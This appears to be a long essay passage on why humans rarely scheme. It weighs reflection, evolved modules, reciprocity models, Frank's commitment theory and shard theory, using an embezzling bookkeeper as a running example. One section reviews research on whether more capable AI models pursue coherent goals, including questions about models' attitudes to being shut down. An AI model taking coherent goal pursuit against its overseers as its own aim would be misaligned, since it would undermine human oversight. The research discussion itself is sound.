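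Limited intelligence cannot be the whole reason people mostly do not scheme. Coup plotters and fraudulent executives get around their limits as planners by working with accomplices. Many frauds that last for years require no brilliance, only access to the accounts and little scrutiny at month-end. A dishonest bookkeeper who checks the bank statements herself has a better chance of success than most embezzlers.

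### Would more reflection make people ruthless?

The reflection version survives this objection, because a good planner can still have wants that conflict. Suppose a man prefers a new car to a new kitchen, a new kitchen to a long holiday, and a long holiday to a new car. If he starts with the car and pays 10 euros each time he swaps what he has for something he prefers, after three swaps he has the car again and is 30 euros poorer. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*. A mind that noticed such losses would have reason to resolve the conflicts among its preferences, and one that kept doing so might end up pursuing a single consistent goal. On this view, only a mind well above human ability would get that far, so the decency of clever people is not a counterexample.

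That reply protects the claim, but most evidence about people can then no longer test it. The reply also has a gap, because the money pump works only against contradictory preferences, and caring for other people is not contradictory. A bookkeeper who puts a weight of 60 on every lie has consistent preferences. Reflection would make her ruthless only if it removed that weight, and the demand for consistency gives her no reason to remove it. Hume's honest man can likewise think about his dislike of treachery for as long as he likes and still have it.

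The limited evidence on people who reflect a great deal does not suggest that they are ruthless either. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared professors of ethics with other professors on behavior such as answering students' emails, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. The ethicists behaved about as well as the others. The study tested moral reflection specifically and would not detect hidden wrongdoing such as embezzlement, but ethicists spend their working lives examining what they value.

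Muddled motives also don't seem to make people behave well. Psychopathy often goes with impulsiveness and weak self-control, so some of the people who care least about others also have trouble sticking to a plan. If inconsistency kept people decent, these people should be among the most decent, but they don't seem to be.

### The "hot mess" studies

The reflection version assumes that greater intelligence eventually brings greater consistency. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected the reverse, that cleverer agents are more of a "hot mess". He ran a small survey of 14 scientists he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up a combined list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning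 how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single, self-consistent set of goals. He did not tell them his hypothesis.

The raters judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent, whether they were comparing living creatures, institutions or AI models. This would reverse the reflection version. People's intelligence would cause their inconsistency, and making them more intelligent would not fix it.

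Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and gave several reasons for caution. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. Cleverer creatures may also seem less coherent only because observers understand fewer of their reasons. A crow, for example, may be as consistent as a sea anemone but harder to understand. He also allowed that sufficiently intelligent beings might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as defenders of the reflection version expect.

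People with low coherence can still do harm. Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring effectiveness as total ability multiplied by the share of that ability that serves a consistent end. If ability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 40. For the same reason, Jakub argued in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings than how coherent it is.

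A follow-up, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), used measurements instead of opinions, though of AI models rather than people. It gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into *bias*, the part that repeats, as when a model chooses the same wrong answer every time, and *variance*, the part that varies from one attempt to the next. The paper calls the share of total error that comes from variance error-incoherence. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's own attitudes to matters such as being shut down.

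The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Answers from the long attempts still varied more, although they were about as accurate. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more consistent or slightly less so, and the slight decline was noisy. Averaging many answers reduced the variance, but a person or machine acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again.

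A forum critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the results for size were mixed at best and leaned towards the opposite conclusion, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. It also objected to the measure, which can rate a model as less coherent after it has become much better at its task. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 9 to 1 while its variance stays at 1, its total error drops from 10 to 2, but its error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. A reply, apparently from the research team, accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

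The main models date from 2025, and newer ones have surpassed them. Nearly all the tasks also had right answers or agreed targets, unlike the choice of what to want from life. The finding about length is the most likely to apply to humans, since errors can accumulate in any long series of steps that nobody corrects. That would help to explain why long schemes fail, and perhaps why sensible people avoid them. It would not explain why someone stays honest when they could take money in one safe step.

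## Evolved modules: inherited mechanisms in place of one general planner

This explanation holds that the human mind is a collection of *evolved modules*, special-purpose mechanisms that natural selection shaped to solve one recurring problem each. One module makes a bookkeeper feed her children, and another makes her resent a friend who never pays for lunch. No module searches all her possible actions for the plan that would bring her the most money or power. If she looks for a cheaper mortgage but never for ways to rob her employer, the reason may be that she has no single planning faculty she could use for both.

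### How selection would build such a mind

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby did more than anyone to develop this view. Their *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law* (2006) starts from the premise that the brain's function is to use information to direct behaviour. Selection kept the mechanisms that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and those ancestors mostly lived in hunter-gatherer bands of 25 to 100 people, many of them related. The problems they faced differed greatly from one another. A mechanism that is good at choosing nutritious food will be bad at choosing a mate, so selection should have produced many mechanisms instead of one. Complex new mechanisms take thousands of years to evolve, so people today still have the ones that suited life in those bands.

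Several of these mechanisms would deal with other people. *Morality as Natural History* (Curry, 2004) distinguishes four kinds of cooperation that evolution can produce: helping relatives, coordinating for mutual benefit, exchanging favours, and settling conflicts without a damaging fight. Each calls for different behaviour. For example, parents need to help a baby without expecting repayment in order to raise it, but a trader who gave to strangers that freely would soon have nothing left.

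Some proposed mechanisms are narrower still. Hunter-gatherers often share meat with the whole band but share most plant food only within the family. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this difference to luck. Among the Aché of Paraguay, hunters come home with nothing four times out of ten even when they make a real effort, so everyone does better by pooling the catch. Gathering depends more on effort, so pooling plant food would mostly reward people who worked less. In experiments by Kameda and colleagues, Japanese and American students were also more willing to share money that came from a lucky process than money that didn't, even when both took the same effort to get. This fits an inherited rule about luck, but the students could also have learned from the people around them to share windfalls.

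A person built this way acts on adaptations without calculating what they were for. A man could father dozens of children with little effort or expense by donating to sperm banks, but few men try, and the banks often have to pay for donations. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, but it works without any wish for them. Aversion to sibling incest also works without a calculation of its purpose. Cosmides and Tooby report that how wrong people find sibling incest depends partly on how long they lived with an older sibling of the opposite sex as children, which was a good sign of kinship in ancestral bands. When an interviewer asks people to assume consent and perfect contraception, they run out of reasons but still insist that it is wrong.

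A general planner could find the bookkeeper's longer plan against the owner and her suspicious colleague by starting from the goal of more money and working backwards through everything that might lead to it. If her mind is modular instead, dealing with the owner activates her mechanism for exchange, so she considers things such as whether he pays her fairly and whether she owes him a favour. Dealing with the colleague activates her mechanism for friends and allies. Neither mechanism leads her to work out how much money she could make from the owner's trust, so the plan never occurs to her and she doesn't need a scruple to reject it. She could think of it if somebody asked her to, but nothing in her ordinary dealings prompts her to look for it.

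Cosmides and Tooby do expect some tendency to free-ride when circumstances permit, because selection also works against wasted effort. But then it is unclear why selection didn't produce a mechanism that cooperated when anyone might notice and cheated whenever it was safe. Such a mechanism should seemingly have left more offspring than one that was merely honest.

### Not knowing who will come back

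The article *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* notes that people tip waiters they will never see again, though the tip helps no relative and earns neither repayment nor reputation. People are also generous in the *dictator game*, a laboratory experiment in which one person alone decides how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous stranger.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argued that such generosity comes from sometimes mistaking a one-time encounter for the start of a longer relationship, a mistake that was worth risking. People never know for certain that they will not meet someone again. They lose a little if they cooperate with a stranger who then disappears, but if they cheat someone who turns out to be a neighbour for the next twenty years, they lose everything the two could have done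 for each other.

To test this, they simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. They paired the agents at random and assigned each pair either a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or a series of rounds. Each agent then received a number as a clue to which kind of game it was in. Higher numbers were more common in repeated games, but the two ranges overlapped, so the clue could mislead. An agent could cooperate by playing *tit-for-tat*, helping in the first round and then copying the partner's last move, or it could refuse to cooperate in every round. Agents with higher scores left more offspring.

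In the first set of simulations, the agents judged which kind of game was more likely as accurately as the clue allowed. Only the way they acted on that belief could evolve, and at the start they almost never cooperated if they thought the game was a single round. In one case, half the games were single rounds, helping took 1 point from the helper and gave the partner 3, and an agent that believed it was in a single round was wrong 16% of the time. Agents with that belief evolved to cooperate 87% of the time if repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time if they lasted ten.

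A short calculation shows why. Suppose the partner is willing to cooperate. In a ten-round game, two cooperators gain 2 points each per round, or 20 in all, whereas an agent that refuses from the start gets 3 points once and nothing more. Cooperating is therefore worth 17 points more if the game is repeated, and 1 point less if it is not. With a 16% chance of a repeated game, the expected advantage of cooperating is

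0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1 = 1.88 points.

If a repeated game lasts ten rounds, cooperation has the advantage whenever the chance of a repeated game is above 1 in 18 (about 5.6%). With five rounds, the break-even chance is 1 in 8. When Delton and colleagues made the clue more reliable, so that agents who believed a game had only one round were wrong just 7% of the time, agents in the ten-round case still cooperated 47% of the time.

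In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but how much evidence they needed to form one could evolve. They became very hard to convince that a game was a single round. They cooperated in about 60% of the games that really were single rounds and refused to cooperate in only about 1% of the repeated ones. Delton and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to cheating that seems unobserved, since people can be wrong about that too, but they did not simulate it. That extension is the part most relevant to the bookkeeper, who may be wrongly sure that nobody will look at the storage account again.

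### What the simulations assume

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, disputed the idea that the agents had evolved a generous bias. They found that the evolved behaviour matches what an unbiased rational agent would do with the same information. The calculation above contains only points and probabilities, so a ruthless consequentialist unsure of meeting the stranger again would also have cooperated. In terms of the sum, the agents behave well because of p and L, and the simulation does not show that h evolved.

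An inherited habit would still differ from a fresh calculation when conditions change. If a trustworthy experimenter said that an encounter was anonymous and final, the ruthless consequentialist would cheat at once, while someone with the inherited habit might go on being generous. This requires the habit to be fairly insensitive to new information. The model assumes such insensitivity, because its agents choose a strategy at the start and cannot change it as they learn how long the relationship will last. When Zimmermann and Efferson let agents adjust, generosity in single encounters no longer evolved reliably. Presumably an agent that can wait for evidence of a lasting relationship has less reason to risk being generous on its first move.

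Zimmermann and Efferson added that the theory fits poorly with experiments in which people gave more when they saw cues of being watched, such as pictures of eyes. That objection has weakened, because two meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues (2017) found no reliable effect of such cues on generosity.

*Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation* (Zefferman, 2013) had earlier criticized the simulations for limiting agents to two of an infinite number of strategies. Zefferman reran them with other strategies added. Tit-for-tat is known to be vulnerable to a combination of two strategies, a forgiving one that retaliates only after two refusals in a row and a suspicious one that resembles tit-for-tat but refuses in the first round. The forgiving players do well against the suspicious ones and spread, and then the suspicious ones exploit their forgiveness and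 take over. Zefferman found that cooperation in single encounters almost vanished with some mixtures of strategies. He concluded that a talent for learning local norms would serve people better than an automatic tendency to cooperate.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, replied that their model predicts this. In Zefferman's uncooperative mixtures, refusing is the best opening move even in a game that is certain to be long, so mistaking a long game for a short one does a player no harm. They had assumed cooperation in long relationships, without trying to explain how it began, and asked what uncertainty would add. Their example is a job candidate at an airport who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger and meets him the next day as the head of the department.

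That is a fair defence of the model, but it makes the explanation depend on long relationships having rewarded cooperation in the first place. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found that repetition alone may not be enough. In their simulations, players could transfer any amount, not just help or refuse. In most runs, generous players spread first. The population then drifted slightly, which let in "ambiguous" players, who give more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one. After them came players who always give a little less than they received. Cooperation collapsed, and lengthening the games from 100 to 1,000 encounters made little or no difference. Cooperation survived much better when groups also competed with one another. The strategies that evolved then were generous with members of the same group and stingy with outsiders. People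 behaved the same way when the team ran a similar game in Papua New Guinea.

None of these models easily explains why employees reported lost wallets more often when the wallets held more money. If people return a wallet because they might one day meet the owner, a larger sum should make keeping it more tempting, unless they also expect the owner to be much angrier.

### Being visibly unable to cheat

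The economist Robert Frank offered a different answer in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that an honest disposition can benefit a person if other people can see it. In *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) summarises the idea as emotions working as commitment devices. Guilt stops people from cheating even when they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when the punishment itself leaves them worse off. These emotions bring a benefit because others want guilt-prone people as partners and are afraid to cross people who would retaliate.

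In an example similar to Frank's, everyone enters one business venture with one partner. Two honest partners earn 4 points each, and two cheats earn 2 each. If a cheat pairs with an honest person, the cheat earns 6 and the honest person earns nothing. If everyone can see who is honest, honest people choose one another and earn 4, while the cheats are left with one another and earn 2. Frank therefore argues in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that it can be an advantage to always be honest, even on occasions when honesty loses money.

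If nobody can tell honest people from cheats, the result reverses. Let x be the share of honest people in the population. An honest person who takes a partner at random earns 4x on average, and a cheat earns 6x + 2(1 − x), or 4x + 2. Cheats always earn 2 points more, so honesty dies out.

Suppose instead that a person can give up 1 point to check a partner's character, and that the check never fails. An honest person who checks gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. When 90% of people are honest, accepting the first partner who comes along yields 3.6 points on average, so nobody checks and cheats become more common. When only 60% are honest, it yields 2.4. Honest people then check, cheats can partner only with one another, and honesty spreads again. The population settles at about 75% honest, where checking and not checking both yield 3 points.

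Now suppose half the cheats can mimic honesty well enough to pass the check. If half the population is honest, two thirds of those who pass are honest, so an honest person who checks can expect 4 × ⅔ − 1, or about 1.7 points. Accepting the first comer without checking yields 2. With mimics this good, checking lowers an honest person's expected score at any mixture of honest people and cheats. Nobody checks, the cheats stay 2 points ahead, and the advantage of an honest character disappears. Frank's argument therefore depends on honesty being hard to fake.

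The evidence on how well people can spot cheats and liars is mixed. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) let small groups of strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma in private, and asked each to predict what the others would do. About a quarter of all players refused to cooperate, compared with well over half of those whom others expected to refuse. But Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined many lie-detection experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Half an hour of conversation may reveal more than a short recorded statement, and years of working together may reveal still more.

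Friedman, in *The Rational Bully*, describes a similar balance, in which more dishonesty makes people more watchful, and this makes dishonesty less profitable. The best con men still profit from their talents, but most other people do better by being honest. If that is right, a small group of skilled cheats should persist among a largely honest majority. The surveys of lying did find a small group of prolific liars, but cannot show whether those people are skilled.

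One advantage of Frank's argument over the simulations is that it predicts a real h. A bookkeeper who reconsidered her honesty whenever she had a safe chance to steal would not have the character that made the owner trust her. If she got the job because the owner could see that stealing would make her feel guilty, it will still make her feel guilty in her last week, when her job no longer depends on her honesty.

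### A mechanism for catching cheats

The best-known evidence for a social module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The puzzle is to work out which cards you need to turn over to find out whether they break the rule "If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 breaks the rule. Most people pick D alone or D and 3.

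Cosmides (1989) compared rules of this kind with rules about exchange. In one story, a man in an unfamiliar culture may eat cassava root, a prized aphrodisiac, only if he has a tattoo on his face. Each card stood for a man, with what he was eating on one side and whether he had a tattoo on the other. About three quarters of the students correctly checked the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo, compared with about a quarter who were right on the letters and numbers. When the story instead presented the cassava rule as a description of what people ate in different places, students did no better than on the letters and numbers, so the strange content did not explain the difference.

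She also reversed the rule to read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logic now requires checking the man with a tattoo and the man eating something else. Most students still chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo. This suggests that they were looking for someone who took a benefit without meeting its requirement, and that the exchange story had not improved their logic.

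Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) then tested R.M., a man with damage on both sides of the brain to areas involved in emotion and social judgment. They gave him problems about exchange rules and safety rules, such as wearing a mask when working with toxic gas. R.M. solved 70% of the safety problems but only 39% of the exchange problems, while healthy people solved about 70% of each. Two other patients with overlapping but less extensive damage did equally well on both kinds. If people used one general ability for both, R.M. should have done badly on both or on neither. But he was a single patient with damage to several areas, so although his results show that brain damage can impair one kind of reasoning without impairing the other, they don't show that evolution built the two separately.

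Dan Sperber and Vittorio Girotto objected that the card task is a poor test of the theory. In the exchange stories, the experimenter tells people to look for cheats and makes clear what a cheat is, so they only need to pick the cards that fit the description. In the version with letters and numbers, they have to test a conditional rule. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) also got more than half of participants to solve some versions that didn't involve cheating, by making the rule-breaking combination easier to think of and more interesting.

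The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that the rules differ in their logic as well as in their subject. "If a card has a D, it has a 3" makes a claim that may be false, while "If you eat cassava root, you must have a tattoo" imposes a requirement, and whoever imposes it naturally wants to check the people who don't meet it. He also objected more broadly that a cheater-detection module can work only on situations the mind has already recognised as exchanges. Whatever recognises them must be able to consider all sorts of situations, which would make it the fairly general kind of mechanism that the theory was supposed to avoid.

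Cosmides and Tooby's side can answer part of this. Fodor's point about logic cannot explain why R.M. did well on safety rules but badly on exchanges, because safety rules also impose requirements. In later experiments, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) found that people detected fewer violations when the rule-breakers gained nothing or broke the rule by accident, even though the rule was still a requirement. This is harder to explain by logic alone, but people may have learned that deliberate, self-interested violations matter more.

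Byrnes prefers that kind of explanation. He suggests that most people have only a loose grasp of "if" and "then", and succeed when they already know from common sense what the rule is for. He guessed that they would do as well with a rule about keeping a hand off a hot stove. Scores on safety problems fit his guess, although Cosmides and Tooby attribute them to a second module, for dealing with danger. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* that language models also did better on the card task when the rules were realistic. Nobody had built a cheater-detection module into the models, so learning can produce at least some of the pattern, though this does not show that it does so in people.

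Even if the module exists, it explains restraint only indirectly, because it helps people notice when somebody else cheats. Her colleagues' cheater detection lowers p and raises L for the bookkeeper, but her own does not give her a reason to refrain from cheating them.

### Can genes install the idea of cheating?

Byrnes mainly questions how a module could get into the brain. In his 2022 series on brain-like AI, he argues that the cortex and some other regions, together more than 90% of the human brain by volume, *learn from scratch*, meaning that their output is useless at first and becomes useful only through learning during life. Genes can set up the learning procedure and the rough wiring, much as an engineer sets up a neural network before training it, but they cannot fill in what these regions will learn.

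The cortex would have to learn the concept of "cheating". To recognise a false invoice as cheating, the bookkeeper needs to know about invoices, employers and ownership, none of which existed when her genes evolved. She stores that knowledge in neural connections that formed during her life. Another person's connections will differ, so there is no fixed place in the cortex where a gene could attach "feel bad" to "cheating". Byrnes does accept that older parts of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contain inherited circuits. He thinks these shape behaviour chiefly by making some experiences rewarding and others unpleasant, and he is open to inherited adaptations for detecting cheats if they work in this way.

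Experiments on ferrets support part of his view. Mriganka Sur's group rerouted nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed responses to visual features, and the ferrets could use it to see. But its visual maps were less orderly than normal ones, so the region was probably not completely blank to begin with. Seeing is also very different from judging an exchange, so the finding may not apply to social reasoning.

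Modularists reply that a module need not be fully formed at birth, just as teeth and beards appear years later without being learned. Barrett and Kurzban (2006) argued that a module is defined by its specialised function and can develop through learning, as long as it develops reliably. Cosmides and Tooby add that animals learn some connections easily and others only with great effort, which suggests that evolution prepared them for particular lessons. They also cite evidence that autistic children can say which of four sweets a face is looking at but, unlike most four-year-olds, cannot say which one it wants. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a missing inference circuit, although a difference in what the children attend to from infancy could produce the same result.

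This reply narrows the disagreement considerably. Genes could produce an aversion to incest without encoding the idea of a sibling, if they made years of shared childhood dampen attraction. For exchange, people might similarly inherit a dislike of seeing someone they have wronged get angry, and learn the rest. Byrnes could accept that version, but if he is right about the cortex, his objection rules out a ready-made program that recognises cheating in all its forms and steers people away from it.

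### Flexible planners with inherited tools

A strictly modular mind would have trouble with modern fraud, because our ancestors never faced tasks such as inventing a fake supplier. People commit such frauds anyway, just as they build railways, by combining knowledge from many areas to reach a distant goal. This ability may, as a modularist could argue, come from many specialised mechanisms that together look like a general planner. But if those mechanisms can plan a railway together, they can also plan an embezzlement, which makes the claim that nothing in the mind searches for such plans much weaker.

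Inherited scruples might also be expected to fail most often when cheating least resembles anything that happened in a small foraging band. That would fit the finding that people return lost wallets more readily than they declare cash income, since only keeping the wallet harms an identifiable person. But the same reasoning would predict little guilt about false invoices, and many bookkeepers who could easily write one never do.

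Most of the proposed modules would be as useful to a schemer as to anyone else. Being able to tell what someone wants from the direction of their gaze helps both a parent and a swindler. An embezzler who understands what other people count as cheating knows which entries to hide. The mechanisms for alliance help explain how coup plotters can deceive a government while staying loyal to one another, and Cosmides and Tooby name small-scale warfare as one of the two main settings in which unrelated hunter-gatherers cooperate in groups. They also reject the question of whether human nature is good or bad, saying that it consists of programs that carry out their functions. Selection could just as well have produced a module for exploiting people who are too weak to retaliate. Cheater detection does not make cheating the owner unattractive to the bookkeeper, so the theory needs another mechanism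 to explain why she leaves the money alone.

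## Values learned from reward: shard theory

Perhaps the bookkeeper leaves the money alone because of her experiences since birth. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment, proposed this kind of explanation, called *shard theory*, in September 2022. On their account, genes supply a fairly crude reward system, and people develop most of what they care about from it through experience. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions, built up by past reward and triggered by particular situations. The bookkeeper's honesty would be one shard, and her liking for doughnuts would be another.

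### From a juice pouch to a plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. First, the fine wiring of the cortex starts out roughly random, as in Byrnes's account of learning from scratch. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next and learns from its errors, which gradually gives it a model of the world. Third, an inborn reward system makes the thoughts and actions that led to a reward more likely in similar situations.

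Shard theory's main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. Suppose her genes build a circuit that produces a reward when she is hungry and her taste buds detect sugar. She happens to grab a pouch in front of her and takes a sip. The reward reinforces what she did, so she is more likely to reach for the next pouch she sees. So far this is only a reflex, and she won't try to get a pouch that is behind her.

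Later she has a rough model of the room, including things she can't currently see. One day she turns around, sees the pouch she left there, and drinks from it by the old reflex. This time the reward also strengthens turning around when she believes there is juice behind her. After many such episodes she has a juice shard, a cluster of habits to do with juice, some of which depend on where she believes the juice is.

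Planning develops similarly. The baby's brain has already learned to predict what will happen when she moves an arm. Using those predictions to choose a movement gets her more juice, so reward strengthens her tendency to use them. By now she has other shards too. If she keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult, she gets neither, so she learns to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner call the shards' influence on this choice *bidding*. Each active shard makes her more likely to choose plans that she expects to lead to juice, company, or whatever else that shard formed around, and less likely to choose plans that lead away from it. They don't think of shards as small minds with their own picture of the world, and they estimate that most shards are planners only in the sense that a thermostat is.

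The juice shard bids for juice rather than reward because the thoughts that reward strengthened were about a pouch, not a circuit in her brain. Pope and Turner think this explains why so few people want an electrode in their brain's reward centre, even if they believe it would feel wonderful. Someone with the electrode would drink less juice, so the juice shard bids against it. Pope and Turner accept that people can also acquire shards for pleasant feelings themselves.

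The bidding that shard theory describes resembles a mechanism neuroscientists have found in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Different regions of its brain each drive one behaviour, such as fleeing or clinging to a rock, and send signals to a structure called the striatum. The striatum holds back every behaviour until one region's signal is strong enough to release its own. But these regions compete over what to do right now, and their specialities are probably inherited. The lamprey is therefore evidence for competition inside the brain, but not that the competitors are learned or can judge a plan lasting several years.

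### A friend's bakery

Suppose a girl called Nora shares her crayons with her friend Ida, and Ida smiles. Pope and Turner suggest that people may have a crude inborn smile detector that triggers a reward. If so, the smile strengthens Nora's habits of sharing and of noticing what Ida wants. After hundreds of afternoons like this, she has a friendship shard. Her father thanks her for owning up to a broken cup, and is cold to her all evening when he finds another broken cup hidden behind the sofa. She develops an honesty shard from many such episodes.

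When Nora and Ida are both thirty, Ida tells Nora in confidence about some cheap premises where she wants to open a bakery. Nora could sign the lease first and claim that the landlord had approached her. Shard theory has no units, but suppose for illustration that the money gives this plan a bid of +50. Nora's friendship shard bids −40, and her honesty shard bids −25 because she would have to keep up the lie. The total is −15, so she drops the plan. The two negative bids make up an h of 65 in the sum from the first section.

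Pope and Turner think that people usually build plans one step at a time, and that their shards react to each unfinished plan. If Nora's first step is lying to Ida's face, she may give up before working out the profit. The bookkeeper may also abandon the scheme at its first step for the same reason.

The bids also depend on the situation, because a shard is most active in situations like those in which it formed. Nora's friendship shard formed mostly in Ida's company. If she is alone at night when the landlord emails, she might feel only −15 from friendship and −10 from honesty, since signing a lease doesn't resemble the lies her father scolded her for. The total would then be +25, so she would sign.

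Pope and Turner use the same idea to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. It may also help explain why people often return lost wallets but underreport self-employment income. Children often have to give back other people's toys, but they have no similar experience with reporting income.

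### Turning down a ruthless future

Suppose someone offers Nora a pill that would remove her scruples and make her much richer. She judges it like any other plan. She predicts that after taking it she would betray Ida, so her present friendship shard weighs against taking it. Pope and Turner give the example of a pill that makes people 10% more comfortable with murder, which most people would refuse for the same reason. Agents with all sorts of goals have reason to protect those goals from change, and in these cases the protected goals are decent ones.

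People already manage their future motives in smaller ways. Some shoppers avoid the sweets aisle because they know that seeing sweets will tempt them. An agent that only weighed sweets against health and leisure would decide whether to buy them, and would have no reason to take a longer route to avoid the aisle.

But a shard can also favor actions that would remove another shard. Someone who is terrified of spiders might gladly take a pill to remove the fear. If Nora came to see her loyalty as a similar weakness, she might try to get rid of it, and the theory doesn't rule this out. She might also become ruthless without ever deciding to. She tells one convenient lie and gains from it, the reward strengthens the habit, and the next lie is a little easier. Hume described something similar when he remarked that moderate cheats tend to give in to larger temptations. The pill argument doesn't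 exclude this gradual change, because Nora never faces a choice about what kind of person to become.

### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a long critique of shard theory in October 2022. He thought it came too close to treating the mind as a blank slate, with genes supplying a few simple rewards and experience supplying everything else. He cited evidence on *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 49%. Personality traits are about 40% heritable, and Miller listed evidence that political, religious and moral values are partly heritable too.

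Miller also pointed out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that children's helpful behaviour became more heritable between the ages of two and seven. He argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up the reward system before birth and experience shaped everything after that.

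Pope was surprised by the criticism, because he himself guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He replied that shard theory restricts how genes can influence values, not how much. Turner suggested that genes might change how well particular brain regions learn, or their rough initial wiring. Mathematical ability is heritable, for example, even though our ancestors had no algebra for selection to act on. Genes could also change what people find rewarding. If Nora's smile detector is unusually sensitive, she will find an afternoon with Ida more rewarding than her brother would, and her friendship shard will grow stronger.

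Byrnes thought this could also explain the rise with age. A child whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing cannot become an authoritarian before hearing of such ideas. Adults have had more time to find the opinions and company that suit them.

I find no way in which heritability alone could settle this, because it measures differences between people and not how a trait develops.

 

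Nearly everyone has two feet because of their genes, yet the heritability of the number of feet is close to zero, since most people with fewer than two lost one to an accident or illness. Basketball skill, by contrast, is partly heritable because height is. We therefore could not determine whether people inherit an honesty circuit from the heritability of honesty alone, whether it was high or low.

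Miller also points out that, in most twin studies, growing up in the same home does little to make people alike as adults. This is harder for shard theory to explain. If her parents' praise and scolding built Nora's honesty shard, an adopted brother should have acquired a similar one. Pope and Turner could answer that two children in one house get different rewards, or that friends matter more than parents, but then it is hard to tell which rewards built the shard. Twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they cannot detect the effect of a lesson that everyone in it receives. Studies of infants and comparisons between societies are more useful here.

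### Do babies prefer helpers?

Pope and Turner infer that young babies have no recognisable values, because they do not yet have a model of the world that contains things to value. An experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) suggested otherwise. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered infants the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. It is hard to see what rewards could have taught a six-month-old to care how one stranger treats another.

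Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. A related puppet show had one character help another to open a box while a third hindered it, and in the original study 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to reproduce that finding.

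Lucca, Yuen and colleagues then repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, 567 of whom qualified for the analysis. About 49% preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, about 56% preferred the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

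This seriously weakens the best-known evidence for inborn moral preferences, but it does not show that infants have none. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference for helpers in a different scene, involving a ball, when researchers measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the less noisy measure. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ten years of work by the consortium behind the hill replication, concludes that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of current methods. An inherited preference could also first appear after infancy.

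### What children learn from their society

Young children help other people, and not only in rich countries. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* describes children in a small-scale rural society who helped whether or not anyone signalled a need. An inherited tendency to help could explain this, but so could rewards that children meet almost everywhere, such as smiles.

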